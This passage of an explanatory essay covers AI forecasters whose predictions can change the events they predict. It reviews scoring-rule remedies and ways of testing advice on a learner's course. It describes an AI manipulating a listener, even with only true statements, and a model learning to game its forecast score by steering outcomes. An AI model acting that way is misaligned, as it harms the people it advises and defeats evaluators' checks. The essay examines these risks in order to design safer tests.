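Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, instead estimate the gap between the forecast q and the true probability p, and score only that. If an event could be repeated independently under the same conditions, giving outcomes x₁ and x₂, the product (q − x₁)(q − x₂) would average to (q − p)². This might suit a daily event, but Ana takes her course only once. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, combines a different class of scores with audits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training a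 predictor to be indifferent to the effects of its predictions, and leaving any choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to a separate system with explicit, audited criteria. All of these methods were designed for AIs that state forecasts, but a persuader has many more ways to influence a listener.

For now, the safest remedy is to exclude events that the AI or its listener can influence. Requiring the AI to be honest isn't enough, because it could talk Ana into quitting using only true statements about how tired she is. Unannounced questions don't solve the problem either, because quitting makes the answers to many questions about her evenings easier to predict.

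The tram question is suitable because Ana's opinion won't affect the builders, but whether an AI can influence an event depends on how many people use it. A message that won't start a bank run when one customer hears it might do so when ten million hear it. Testers should exclude questions about listeners' own behaviour from any test. If the AI is widely used, they should also exclude questions about share prices, close elections and other events that depend on what many people believe.

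An AI trained on past events can't improve its score during training by influencing them, since nothing it says can change them. Hudson warns that a model trained this way might still learn to choose whatever forecast scores best, and then use any influence it later gains over events to improve its score. Choosing between versions of the AI by their scores on live questions could also favour those that make events predictable.

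People will keep asking AIs about their own plans, and a developer will want to know whether the answers help. To find out, the tester can ask Ana beforehand what she wants from the course, check later whether she got it, and compare her outcome with those of similar people who didn't use the AI. This measures whether the advice was useful without rewarding the AI for making her predictable.
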